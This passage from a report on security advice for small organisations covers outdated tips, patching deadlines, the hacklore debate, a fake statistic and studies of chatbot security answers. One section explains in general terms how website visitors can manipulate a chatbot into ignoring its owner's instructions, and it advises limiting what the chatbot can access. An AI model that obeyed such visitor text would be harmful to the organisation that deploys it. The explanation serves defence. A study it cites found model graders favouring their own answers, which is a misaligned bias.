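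### A better option appears: codes by text message

Text-message codes are still good at stopping someone who has only the password, which was their original purpose. In Microsoft's data, they did this almost as well as its authenticator app. They look worse now mainly because Apple and Google built passkeys into their phones in late 2022, and a fake site can't collect a passkey, unlike a code.

NIST now classes codes sent by text or phone call as "restricted". A service may still use them, but it must offer another method and should watch for warning signs such as a recently changed SIM card. A service at the middle of NIST's three security levels, which requires two factors, must also offer at least one phishing-resistant method. Codes from an authenticator app do not qualify, since a person can type those into a fake page too. NIST has ruled out codes sent by email, along with phone prompts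 that the user approves without transferring a code between the two devices. Attackers had been sending people repeated prompts until someone approved one to make them stop.

NIST also says in the standard that it may change the status of text codes as threats change, so anyone who repeats the current rule should include a date.

Advice against text-message codes becomes dangerous when someone shortens it. "Text codes are insecure" is defensible as a comparison with passkeys, but a badminton club that reads it may turn its codes off and rely on passwords alone, which is much worse. It is safer to give an order of preference: a passkey where the account offers one, otherwise an authenticator app, otherwise text messages, all of which are better than a password alone.

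### Platforms take over the job, and menus move

Some tips become unnecessary because a product takes over the task. People used to be told to check for "https" before typing anything into a page. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome 154, due a year later, would ask the user's permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. With that setting on, the useful advice is to keep the browser updated and take its warnings seriously. If an assistant still includes the "https" tip, a busy trustee has less attention for the rule about bank details.

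Directions go out of date even faster. Help Net Security reports that Google replaced the padlock with a neutral "tune" icon from Chrome 117, in 2023. Older guides that told readers to click the padlock to see a site's settings were then wrong, although the settings were still there. An expert would find them in a few seconds, but a trustee who cannot find a menu may wrongly conclude that the charity's account lacks the feature and give up on it.

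### Attacks speed up: the "vulnerability patch wave"

The Stack reported that in 2024 the NCSC suggested installing routine updates within five days on internet-facing systems and within a week for operating systems and applications. Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) gives the full range as 5 to 14 days.

Then in May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, published the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Its argument starts with technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when companies put short-term gains ahead of solid products. Much software contains flaws that nobody has noticed for years. AI tools can now find these flaws in bulk, so software makers have to fix many at once, and their customers receive a rush of updates. Attackers also get a hint from each update about what was wrong in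 the older version, so anyone who installs it late is exposed to a flaw that is no longer secret.

Early figures also suggested that AI models were getting better at finding vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* quotes Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, on 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found and Mozilla had just fixed. The previous model had found 22. Computer Weekly still left open whether such models would matter much or were "a load of hot air". In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks, which makes the second view hard to defend.

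Deadlines for installing security updates have tightened as well. In *How quickly should you install security updates?*, dated 2 December 2026, Adkins writes that Cyber Essentials still allows 14 days for serious fixes but that the NCSC now expects them within hours on internet-facing systems. This is a second-hand summary from someone whose firm sells help with Cyber Essentials, so the exact wording is worth checking with the NCSC. An article for local firms by the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) calls the 14-day window "a hard requirement".

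Many small offices install updates once a month, when somebody remembers. If updates come out evenly over a 30-day month and the office installs them all on one fixed day, they wait 15 days on average. Those released in the first 16 days of the cycle miss a 14-day deadline.

| Deadline | Updates that a monthly routine installs late |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 53% |
| 7 days | 77% |
| 5 days | 83% |
| 1 day | 97% |

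Real releases are less evenly spread than this. Microsoft has long released most of its Windows fixes on one day a month, so an office that patches the day after gets those fixes promptly but does no better on other software. Even so, a monthly routine breaks the Cyber Essentials rule about half the time, and it can meet a deadline measured in hours only by luck.

Ordinary browser updates can deliver all 271 Firefox repairs to a laptop, so a twelvefold increase in flaws does not mean twelve times the work, and an assistant should not tell the eight-person charity to patch by hand every day. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC recommends using suppliers' automatic updates where they exist. The charity should turn these on for every laptop, phone and browser, and restart the devices when asked. The manager can then spend the two hours a month on whatever does not update itself, starting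 with anything that strangers can reach over the internet, such as the website's plug-ins and the office router. To do this, the manager needs a list of what the charity owns, which is also where the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to begin.

Some equipment will be too old to receive updates. The NCSC advises bringing it back into support or replacing it, and in November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A charity with £500 a year spends little because it has to, and one replacement laptop could use up most of that money.

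Automatic updates occasionally break things. In 2024 the NCSC reminded organisations to test updates first and consider a phased roll-out, but an office with eight laptops and no technician has nowhere to test. For ordinary office software, a late update is now probably a greater risk than a bad one. A clinic with software that controls medical equipment should ask the supplier before changing anything.

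### Still unsettled: a chatbot on the organisation's own website

Some advice is still unsettled rather than out of date. For example, a small organisation can now add a chatbot to its website in an afternoon to answer questions about opening hours or how to donate, but outsiders can manipulate the chatbot into ignoring its owner's instructions. This is possible because the language model receives the owner's instructions and the visitor's message as one stream of text. Filters and better training reduce the problem, but developers have no fully reliable way to make the model follow only the owner's instructions.

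The NCSC and other official bodies therefore advise limiting what the chatbot can reach. The charity should assume that a stranger will eventually get the chatbot to reveal anything it can read and do anything it has permission to do. If it can read only pages that are already public, the worst result is an embarrassing answer. Connecting it to the donor database, the shared mailbox or the refund system risks much more serious harm. An owner who still wants those connections needs a specialist. As of the end of 2026, a supplier's promise that its product is immune to this kind of manipulation deserves scepticism.

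This limit should last longer than any particular filter. Like deleting a departed volunteer's login, it removes access that an attacker could misuse.

### Sorting advice by shelf life

Some parts of the advice on updates go out of date faster than others. The NCSC's 2024 principle, "update by default", ideally automatically, still fits its 2026 warning, but the recommended number of days for installing updates fell sharply in between. The setting that turns on automatic updates can move whenever a supplier redesigns its menus. *Baseline for Vulnerability Management*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), borrows an NCSC principle that can stay valid when the recommended number of days changes, because it mentions "best-practice timescales" without fixing a number.

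An adviser can sort tips by what would make them wrong. If a redesigned menu or a new deadline could make a tip wrong, somebody should check it on the day it is used. If only a new standard, a new product or a change in criminals' habits could do so, a yearly review is enough. A tip that depends only on facts that change slowly, such as criminals wanting money and equipment failing, should stay correct for years.

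| Common tip | Shelf life | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phone a known number before changing a supplier's bank details | Years | Criminals controlling the supplier's phone line as easily as its email |
| Delete logins and services that nobody uses | Years | Hard to imagine |
| Keep a backup out of an attacker's reach and practise restoring it | Years | Data that nobody can lose or lock |
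| Install updates by default | Years | Bad updates doing more harm than attacks |
| Use a passkey, otherwise an app code, otherwise a text code | Review yearly | A better method, or a change in NIST's rules |
| Change a password after a compromise, not on a schedule | Review yearly | New research, or passkeys replacing passwords |
| Use at least 15 characters if a password is the only protection | Review yearly | A revised standard |
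| Look for spelling mistakes in suspicious emails | Review yearly (now expired) | Attackers writing well, which has happened |
| Install serious fixes within 14 days | Look up on the day | A new deadline |
| Open this menu to turn on MFA | Look up on the day | A redesign |

Some of these placings are debatable. The rule about phoning suppliers should still work even though software can now imitate voices, because the bookkeeper makes the call, to a number the charity already had. An impostor who rings the office gains nothing from imitating the supplier's voice if the bookkeeper hangs up and dials that number.

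It seems safer not to treat the advice against scheduled password changes as permanent, even though the evidence has supported it since 2010. The opposite rule had been standard practice for more than 25 years when Zhang and colleagues tested it, and it must have looked permanent too. The 15-character minimum could be revised, like the 14-day patching deadline, but NIST's last two editions date from 2020 and 2025, so a yearly check is plenty. The patching deadline also used to need only a yearly check, but since the events of 2026 it has needed checking more often.

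Signs of fraud that the attacker controls, such as spelling, a logo or a padlock, never belong in the stable group, however well they work now. Any yearly review after 2022 should have caught the problem with spelling mistakes.

An assistant working from memory is most likely to get the details wrong, and these are also the easiest part to check. For British organisations, the NCSC's *Cyber security advice for small to medium sized organisations* is the official place to start, while the email provider's help pages are better for finding settings in the menus. An assistant that cannot look anything up can still name the setting and explain what it does, so the manager knows what to search for.

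## Which popular tips are folk remedies, and who disagrees?

A folk remedy is a popular security tip that people repeat confidently without evidence that it prevents common harms. The eight-person charity probably follows a few. For example, one trustee might refuse to use café Wi-Fi, and a volunteer might carry a special cable for charging a phone at the airport.

### The hacklore letter

On 24 November 2025 Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo and the US Democratic National Committee, launched a campaign against such tips, which he called "hacklore", a blend of hacking and folklore. "We used to wear amulets to keep ourselves safe," Lord says in CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. He adds that people can give security only so much attention.

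The campaign's main document is Hacklore's *An Open Letter* (2025), which more than 80 security professionals had signed at launch. The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025) put the number at roughly 100 by 5 December. The signers include Jen Easterly, former director of CISA, Ciaran Martin, former head of the NCSC, and Lisa Plaggemier, who runs the National Cybersecurity Alliance. They reject all six tips below, but the grades in the last column also take account of the signers' critics.

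| Tip | The signers' reason for retiring it | Grade for an ordinary small organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid public Wi-Fi | Large-scale compromises are very rare, and encryption protects traffic even on open networks | Contested |
| Never scan QR codes | No evidence of widespread crime from scanning itself; the danger is a scam on the page that opens | Conditional |
| Never charge devices from public USB ports | No verified cases affecting everyday users; modern devices ask before transferring data | Unfounded |
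| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio in contactless payment) | Attacks are extremely rare and typically need special equipment, a nearby attacker and an unpatched device | Unfounded |
| Clear cookies (files that let a website recognise a browser) regularly | Little security benefit, and websites have other ways to track people | Unfounded for security, conditional for privacy |
| Change passwords regularly | No evidence that it reduces crime, and it often leads to weaker or reused passwords | Unfounded, except after a compromise |

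In place of these tips, the signers recommend automatic updates, MFA (with passkeys where possible and text codes as a last resort), long and unique passwords, and a password manager. They ask employers to make it easy for staff to report anything suspicious and to build systems in which one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. They also want software makers to take more of the responsibility for security.

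The letter cites no studies, so it is evidence only of what experts agree on. Experts who disagreed didn't sign, so the number of signatures can't show how many disagreed. Some signers also have an interest in the replacements it recommends. They include security chiefs at 1Password and Dashlane, which sell password managers, and the head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The advice is still good, but it deserves the same scrutiny as a VPN company's advice about café Wi-Fi.

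For a charity, the bigger problem is that the recommendations don't mention backups or phoning a supplier before changing its bank details. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026), Lord says the campaign covers the security of accounts and devices and leaves financial scams and privacy to others, which partly explains the omissions. That is a reasonable limit for a campaign, but an assistant that gave the charity only the letter's list would leave it exposed to payment fraud and ransomware.

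### What public Wi-Fi still exposes

People originally worried that a stranger on the same public Wi-Fi network could read what they sent and received. HTTPS now mostly prevents this. *Public Wi-Fi Security and the Spread of Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt* (2026), a conference paper, calls the blanket warning against public Wi-Fi a "security myth" and argues that encryption now protects people from nearly all common network attacks. The paper also proposes user studies and a systematic analysis of security advice, because the evidence against the myth still needs strengthening.

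Some official bodies disagree. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Wi-Fi security (ITSP.80.002)* describes rogue access points, devices that pretend to be a venue's own network, as "common" in coffee shops and airports. Even if they are common, HTTPS still encrypts traffic that passes through them. *UCR computer scientists reveal Wi-Fi security flaws* (Danelski, 2026) reports that researchers found a way around the feature that is supposed to keep users of the same Wi-Fi network apart. The flaw is real, but their demonstration can't show how often criminals use it.

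The attacks on hotels in 2026 are harder to dismiss. Microsoft (2026) has tracked them since early May and attributes them to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The attackers interfere with networks that show guests a sign-in page before letting them online, and Microsoft found "widespread compromise" of such networks in several countries. Zimmermann's *CaptiveCrunch Hotel Wi-Fi* explains the main trick. When a guest's laptop looks up the address of Microsoft 365, the hotel's equipment returns a false one, and the guest lands on a fake sign-in page. Other guests see a failed "verification" check with instructions, which on Android phones include installing an app.

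HTTPS doesn't solve this by itself, since fake sites can use it too. The signers' claim that large-scale compromises through public Wi-Fi are "exceedingly rare" was reasonable in November 2025, but an assistant shouldn't repeat it now without mentioning these attacks.

However, the attacks described here only work if the guest does something. As Zimmermann points out, joining an affected network doesn't mean that harmful software has run. Passkeys and password managers also help against the fake sign-in pages. The attacks therefore support a narrower rule, that people on a hotel's or conference centre's Wi-Fi should never follow a web page's instructions to install something or paste in a command, and should not type a work password into a page that the network opened. A volunteer can still answer email on the library's Wi-Fi, while someone carrying very sensitive files can use a phone's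 mobile connection instead.

### The privacy objection

Low Entropy's blog post *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* agrees with the letter's signers about Wi-Fi, USB charging, Bluetooth and password changes, but accuses them of "privacy nihilism", mostly over cookies. The signers point out that companies can also track people by "fingerprinting", or recognising a browser from its settings and other features. The blogger replies that fingerprinting doesn't identify everyone and that browsers are getting better at resisting it.

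This dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because the blogger doesn't clear cookies either, finding it too inconvenient and seeing no security advantage. The suggested alternative is private browsing windows or separate browser profiles for particular tasks. An assistant can leave cookie-clearing out of a security plan and mention private browsing if somebody asks about tracking.

The objection about QR codes is stronger. A QR code usually sits in one physical place, so opening its link reveals the person's location to the website. If several restaurants use the same company for their menus, that company can build a record of where and when a customer ate and what the meal cost. The blogger opens QR codes in a private window to make this tracking harder.

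Criminals also use QR codes for ordinary fraud. They can put a sticker over the code on a parking meter and collect the payments. Lord answers that the sticker only delivers the scam and doesn't break into the phone. This is correct, but the driver has still given a thief a card number. Advice should therefore depend on what the code is for. Scanning a menu is fine, but anyone making a payment should type in the address or use the official app instead. A charity that prints QR codes on its donation posters should also check occasionally that nobody has covered them.

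### People whom a capable attacker singles out

The letter is for everyday people and small businesses, "as opposed to high-risk individuals". Hacklore's *Additional Resources* lists specialist help for those at higher risk, including Access Now's 24-hour helpline for people and organisations under digital attack.

Lord's newsletter gives an example of writers ignoring this difference. PC World based an article for ordinary readers on a report that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, had written for people such as senior officials, lawyers, journalists, activists and dissidents.

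An assistant can also be wrong to dismiss these tips. A three-person law practice and a charity that supports exiled activists are both small organisations, but they employ people on ANSSI's list, and a foreign intelligence service might well spend time and money on them. For these organisations, staying off hotel Wi-Fi may be sensible, and turning off Bluetooth may be worth the trouble. An assistant has to consider what an organisation does as well as its size, because size is a poor guide to this kind of risk.

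### Why the tips survive

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why bad tips are so hard to get rid of. For example, a single hacked phone would confirm the claim that a phone charged at airport sockets will eventually get hacked, but ten years without trouble wouldn't refute it, because the claim has no deadline.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no evidence can count against the claim that a security tip is necessary. That claim means that every practice that will keep an asset safe follows the tip. To refute it, somebody would have to find a practice that ignores the tip and will still never fail, and nobody can observe that something will never fail.

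A milder claim, that the tip "improves security", is almost as hard to refute. If people who follow it have no fewer incidents than people who don't, a defender can reply that it matters only when another defence fails. The attack may also be too rare for the study to detect. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. Even if a tip prevented it completely, a one-year comparison of a million people who followed the tip with a million who didn't would find only one victim on average, and there would be a 37% chance of finding none.

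As a result, tips pile up, because new attacks add to the list and no observation can remove a tip from it. There is also no good way to rank them. Herley gives the example of somebody with 100 accounts, each needing its own random password of moderate strength. That person would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning 1,362 digits of pi. Nobody can do this, which is partly why password managers exist.

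Herley proposes saying in advance what result would prove a claim wrong. The signers do this better than the people they criticise. They say there are no verified cases of "juice jacking", the theft of data through a charging socket, and a single verified case would refute them. But Herley's argument also applies to the signers' own advice. They recommend long passwords and a different one for each account, and in 2016 Herley could find no testable justification for telling people to do either. Herley adds that this doesn't make such measures worthless, only that nobody was checking whether they worked.

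The people who give advice also don't spend the time or money it takes to follow it. In a 2009 paper on the "rational rejection" of security advice, Herley argued that ignoring advice can be sensible, given the effort involved. If a precaution takes each of the charity's eight staff one minute per working day, it uses about 30 hours a year (8 people × 225 days), which is more than the manager's annual allowance of 24 hours for security. At £15 an hour, the 30 hours come to £450 of staff time. Advisers also have a reason to keep a tip, because they might be blamed if they withdrew it and something then went wrong.

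Agencies therefore have little reason to remove old warnings. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took down its page on juice jacking around the time of the letter. But Lord found that the FCC was still telling travellers not to bank or shop on public Wi-Fi on another page, dated the day after the letter. There, the FCC also suggested deliberately entering the wrong password to see whether they could still connect.

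Vendors also use fear to sell products. The Hacklore Newsletter (2026) mocks a data-blocking cable advertised for "Juice Jacking Prevention". It warns reporters that security vendors have a "structural conflict of interest" and advises them not to rely on computer science academics who haven't recently worked on real breaches. The advice about academics seems too strict, because university researchers were the first to measure what forced password changes achieve, and the Hacklore campaign uses findings of that kind.

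### The 60% claim

The most successful fear-based claim is that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. Nextgov's *How a Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017) traced the figure to a September 2011 Business Insider article that gave no source. Ramon Ray, who wrote the article, later thought the number had come from an expert interviewed for it, but couldn't remember which one.

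A month after the article, the National Cyber Security Alliance, as it was then called, linked to it in a press release about a survey. The number later appeared in an infographic on the Alliance's website, credited to the antivirus company Symantec, which said it had supplied no such figure. By 2017 the claim was in bills in both houses of Congress and in testimony by officials from NIST and the Federal Trade Commission. When Nextgov asked about it, one congressional staffer replied that "the need still exists" whether or not the number was right.

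The National Cybersecurity Alliance, the figure's supposed source, says in its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic* that the figure did not come from its research, that it cannot verify the original source, and that it does not recommend using it. This had little effect. Nextgov's *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress* (2017) reports that the chairman of the House Small Business Committee cited the figure at a hearing about two months after the first exposé. Stradling's *The Hidden Cost of Neglect* (2025) still uses it to urge small firms to spend more on security.

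A rough calculation shows that the 60% figure is implausible. In the latest British government survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack within a year. If 60% of those closed, cyberattacks would shut down about a quarter of all British businesses every year. Even if the figure applied only to the roughly 8% of businesses that suffered a bad outcome, about one British business in twenty would still close each year.

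Better estimates are scarce. The security company Bitdefender describes a later survey, commissioned by the Alliance itself, in which 10% of affected small firms went out of business, compared with 60% in the old claim. But surveys are a poor way to count closed firms, because those firms are no longer there to respond. MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026) cites Adrian Sanabria, a researcher who has spent nearly a decade looking for businesses that closed mainly because of a security incident and has found 35 over a 25-year period. The list is surely incomplete, since a small shop can close without anyone reporting why, but if the 60% claim were true, there would be thousands of examples every year.

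MSP Success also reports that IT providers still put the claim on their sales pages and that AI tools repeat it. A charity might therefore hear it from its IT company, ask an assistant to check, and get the same number. A truthful answer would be that most incidents cost little, a few cost a great deal, and nobody knows what share of small organisations close because of one.

### Four questions for any tip

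Lord's newsletter suggests that reporters ask how often an attack really happens, which product is vulnerable, and whether the flaw has an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. These are good questions to ask about USB sockets, but anyone who applied them to the rule about phoning suppliers would wrongly reject it, because a fake invoice doesn't exploit a software flaw and so has no entry in the catalogue.

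An assistant can judge a tip, including one about fraud, by asking which harm it prevents, how common that harm is, what evidence shows that the tip helps, and what it displaces.

| Tip | Harm prevented | How common | Evidence | What it displaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a data-blocking USB cable | Data theft through a charging socket | No verified cases among everyday users | None that it prevents real thefts | The price of the cable, and some attention |
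| Avoid all public Wi-Fi | Fake sign-in pages and interference with traffic | Rare for most people, but a known risk at hotels since May 2026 | Reports of attacks, but no comparison of people who avoid it with people who don't | Work away from the office |
| Phone a known number before changing a supplier's bank details | Payment fraud | Fraud of any kind followed a breach or attack at 3% of British businesses and 1% of charities in a year | Clear how it works, but no field study | About two minutes per change |

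A rare harm can still be worth preventing if it is bad enough. Only about 1% of British organisations reported ransomware in a year, but losing every file could force a clinic to close, so backups easily pass the test. Frequency also depends on the kind of organisation, so the hotel attacks matter more to a charity for exiled activists than to a badminton club.

A tip can also lack field evidence without being a folk remedy. The rule about phoning suppliers is an example, because it has a clear mechanism and addresses a known crime. The data-blocking cable has an equally clear mechanism, cutting the data connection, but there is no known crime for it to stop.

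People who give security warnings rarely ask what other work a tip will displace. A manager with two hours for security this month could spend them writing a policy on café Wi-Fi and never update the office router. Microsoft says Russian military intelligence has been breaking into vulnerable home and small-office routers on a large scale since at least August 2025, and using them to hijack the requests that computers send to look up web addresses.

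## How accurate are assistants' security answers today?

*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, 2023) reports one of the first tests of chatbots' security advice, run over two days in March 2023. The researchers took 122 misconceptions that earlier research had found among the public, such as the belief that websites using HTTPS are trustworthy. They told ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, that they had heard each claim, and asked whether it was true. On average, the chatbots agreed with 21.3% of the misconceptions.

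The error rate rose to 32.6% when the researchers repeated or reworded their questions. The chatbots took at least two different positions on 44.7% of the misconceptions when the questions were reworded. Asking for sources helped little, because 67.7% of the web addresses ChatGPT supplied and 21.2% of Bard's were invalid.

All 122 claims were false, so a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would have got full marks. The test therefore didn't measure whether the chatbots could recognise good advice. Both models are long obsolete, but some of the same mistakes turn up in later tests.

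### Mostly right, with wrong details

People usually ask open questions rather than checking a rumour. *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 858 such questions, mostly from the help pages of more than 50 government agencies, banks, software makers and similar organisations, and added 42 rewordings. Over six months, five researchers checked GPT-4's 900 answers against official guidance. They rated 73% of the answers fully accurate and 68% fully thorough. Only 415 answers (46%) had no faults, counting irrelevant material and slow starts as faults.

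This standard is strict because the answers averaged about 335 words, and one wrong detail kept an answer from counting as fully accurate. Many of the remaining 27% were probably still useful.

GPT-4's answers were fully accurate for 88% of questions about software updates, 69% about signing in and 61% about antivirus software. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the last two groups scored lower because their questions often named a product. When a question named a product, platform or company, 44% of the answers were accurate, thorough and relevant, compared with 60% when it didn't. This is a problem for the eight-person charity, because its manager eventually has to turn on MFA in a particular email service.

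The researchers then looked for recurring mistakes, and found the same kinds in answers from Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

| Mistake | Answers affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing menu steps | 169 | Gemini sent Safari users to a "Preferences" item that the browser no longer has |
| Old password rules | 65 | GPT-4 recommended a mix of character types and regular changes |
| Missing risks or remedies | 34 | After the theft of a password manager's master password, the models did not suggest changing the passwords stored in it |
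| Products recommended for jobs they cannot do | 19 | Gemini claimed that a VPN protects against phishing |
| Trust in HTTPS | 15 | Llama wrote that HTTPS and a lock icon show that a site is "secure and legitimate" |

Prakash and colleagues checked Gemini and Llama only on questions where GPT-4's answers had been faulty, so the counts show which mistakes were common, but not which model was best.

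A manager will notice a wrong menu step when the menu item isn't there, but the other mistakes are harder to spot. A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts a device's internet traffic and sends it through the VPN company's servers, but it doesn't stop a bookkeeper from typing a password into a fake page. A charity that bought VPNs to prevent phishing would have spent part of its £500 and might be less careful afterwards. GPT-4 was also still recommending regular password changes years after NIST had dropped the rule.

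Some of the researchers' marking is debatable too. Their list of trusted sources included the FCC, which was still warning travellers off public Wi-Fi in late 2025. They relied on two other American agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Security Agency, for the question of whether such networks are safe. An assistant could have lost marks for agreeing with the hacklore letter.

The researchers also criticised Llama for recommending SPF, DKIM and DMARC when asked how to prevent phishing. These are settings that help other email providers spot messages forged in an organisation's name. The criticism is fair if the person asking has a personal email account. But a charity or other small organisation that sends email from its own web domain does need somebody to set up these settings.

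### The poor answers behind a good average

In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about privacy, safety and security, which they took from Reddit posts and reworded as questions to a chatbot. They asked each model every question five times. The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, scored 87%. All but one of the researchers work at Google, which sells a rival model.

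Each answer earned points for including what experts thought important and for leaving out what they thought harmful or unnecessary, so an average of 82% does not mean that 82% of the answers were right. A blank page would score well above zero. In the example Meiklejohn and colleagues work through, it would earn 18 of the 43 points, or 42%.

A score below 65% is poor, and 14% of all answers fell below it. The share of poor answers ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. If a manager asked ten unrelated questions like these, the chance of getting at least one poor answer would be about 52% with GPT 5.0 and 78% with a typical model (1 − 0.93¹⁰ and 1 − 0.86¹⁰).

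Some poor answers recommended far more than people needed to do. One model told a person who suspected malware that the safest course was to get rid of the device. Another suggested that someone who only wanted more privacy in their payment apps open an account at a different bank. Following the first suggestion could use up most of the charity's security budget for the year, when a scan or a clean reinstallation might have solved the problem.

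Others were falsely reassuring. One question came from a person who moved sensitive files into an encrypted vault, then locked the vault and shredded it. Moving a file this way puts an encrypted copy in the vault but deletes the original as usual, so recovery software may still be able to restore it. Many answers praised the encryption and missed this, and the average score on the question was 53%. A clinic that used this method to clear patient records from an old laptop could sell the laptop with the records still on it.

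The models often failed on the same questions. All 18 averaged below 65% on 7% of the questions, or about 32. A manager is likely to check one assistant's answer by asking another, but the two may agree because they are making the same mistake.

New versions brought little improvement in most model families. Scores changed by between −3 and +2 percentage points from one version to the next, except for Qwen, which gained 16. Grok 4.20 scored worse than Grok 4. An owner who got bad advice from one version therefore had little reason to expect the next to correct it.

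Of the topics tested, models scored highest on scams, averaging 88%, and scams are close to what small organisations most often face. They averaged 80% on lost passwords and account recovery. They scored lowest, at 77%, on reporting and removing online content, which matters less to most charities.

### What people actually ask

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University searched a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy, less than 1% of those they searched.

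The researchers read 450 of these prompts closely. A third were requests for general knowledge, often worded like a web search or an exam question. Another 21% were requests for help dealing with a service, such as appealing to Google to unblock an account. Only 12% were about protection, such as whether the shopping app Temu was safe. These shares describe the sample more reliably than they describe users in general, because the researchers took 50 prompts from each of nine categories, which ranged from 336 to 4,847 prompts in the full collection. The people whose prompts were logged were also probably more interested in technology than the average shop owner.

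Kim and colleagues chose 270 prompts that asked for advice or specific information, and put each to five models ten times. Language models used a checklist to score the answers from 1 to 10, where 7 or more means "good".

| Model | Average score | Prompts averaging 7 or more | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
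| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The top three are commercial models, which the researchers ran with web search and extended reasoning. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A small organisation may be using one without knowing it, since other companies build such models into their products. Choosing a different model would matter a lot for such an organisation, because Llama 4's answers averaged "good" on fewer than half of the prompts.

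One of Llama 4's mistakes could easily hurt the eight-person charity. According to its answer, Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for organisations, can automatically delete unused accounts, but Google's own guide contradicts this. A manager who believed the answer would leave the departed volunteer's login open, expecting it to be deleted automatically.

The commercial models look much better here than in *HelpBench*, possibly because most were newer and they could look things up. Another possible reason is that the questions included definitions and multiple-choice items, which are easier than working out what to do about a hacked account.

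The marking may have been more generous as well. Two language models, from the same families as two of the models in the test, wrote the checklists. Two researchers then merged and tidied them, but a mistake both models made could have survived. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 were also biased as scorers. Each gave its own answers the highest marks, so Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of three models.

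*HelpBench* gives the more reliable estimate of how often an assistant misleads people, because two experts worked on the criteria for every question. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that the leading commercial models outperform the open-weight ones they tested.

### Asking the same question again

If a manager checks an answer by asking the same assistant again, getting the same answer is only weak evidence that it is right. Kim and colleagues measured how far each model's ten answers to a prompt supported one another, and found that Llama 4, whose answers were the lowest in quality, was the most consistent.

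Good answers to the same question can also differ. In the paper's example, a user asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS means that a site is safe. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check that the site controls its web address, while according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. The paper presents these as high-scoring answers, although its appendix places the example outside the formal test.

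The first answer is more accurate, but the contradiction would hardly matter to a bookkeeper. Both answers explained that criminals' sites use HTTPS too, and both recommended checking the exact web address. In 2023 Chen and colleagues listed the belief that HTTPS makes a site trustworthy as a misconception, and about a year later it still appeared in Llama's answers. Both of Claude 4.7's answers corrected it. Two answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that outdated advice can disappear from a model's answers.

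A difference in detail can matter more than a contradiction like this. In another example, Gemini 3.1 gave the same default file permissions for a Linux computer in two answers, but only one added stricter settings for private data. Someone who saw only the shorter answer might leave confidential files readable by every user of that computer. The shorter answer contains no mistake, so asking a second time could help here.

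### Judging risk

A manager may also want an assistant to judge how secure the organisation is. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a technology supplier and its answers to 18 security questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures. Five models and 50 professionals rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The models gave lower ratings, averaging 1.94 compared with the professionals' 3.60.

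The models' average risk rating was lower than people's on all 18 questions. The gap was largest for the supplier's hardware list, which covered about 98% of its equipment. People rated the risk at 3.7 and the models at about 1.2. A security professional might reason that the forgotten, unpatched computers are in the missing 2%. Experienced people may also have discounted the supplier's mostly glowing description of its own security.

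Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the supplier is fictional, so nobody can check how risky it was. The professionals disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. Only 21 of the 50 worked in information security, and most of the rest had other technology jobs. The models also differed from one another, and ChatGPT 5's average of 2.92 was not significantly different from the 3.12 given by the less senior professionals.

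The models and the people did largely agree on which answers were more worrying. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This suggests that a manager would do better to ask an assistant "which of these is our weakest point?" than "are we safe?". The evidence is indirect, though, because a mid-sized supplier with audit logs and an incident response team is very different from a charity with eight laptops.

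### Choosing defences on a budget

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can choose the best set of controls for a fixed budget. It represented each problem as an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead from the outside world to the attacker's goal. Each control makes some of the steps less likely to succeed. The attacker's chance of success along a route is the product of the chances at each step, and the attacker takes the route with the highest chance. The best set of controls is therefore the one that makes that highest chance as low as possible.

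Suppose a thief can steal the charity's money either by using a stolen email password or by sending an invoice from a lookalike address. The charity can afford two of the three controls below. All the numbers are invented.

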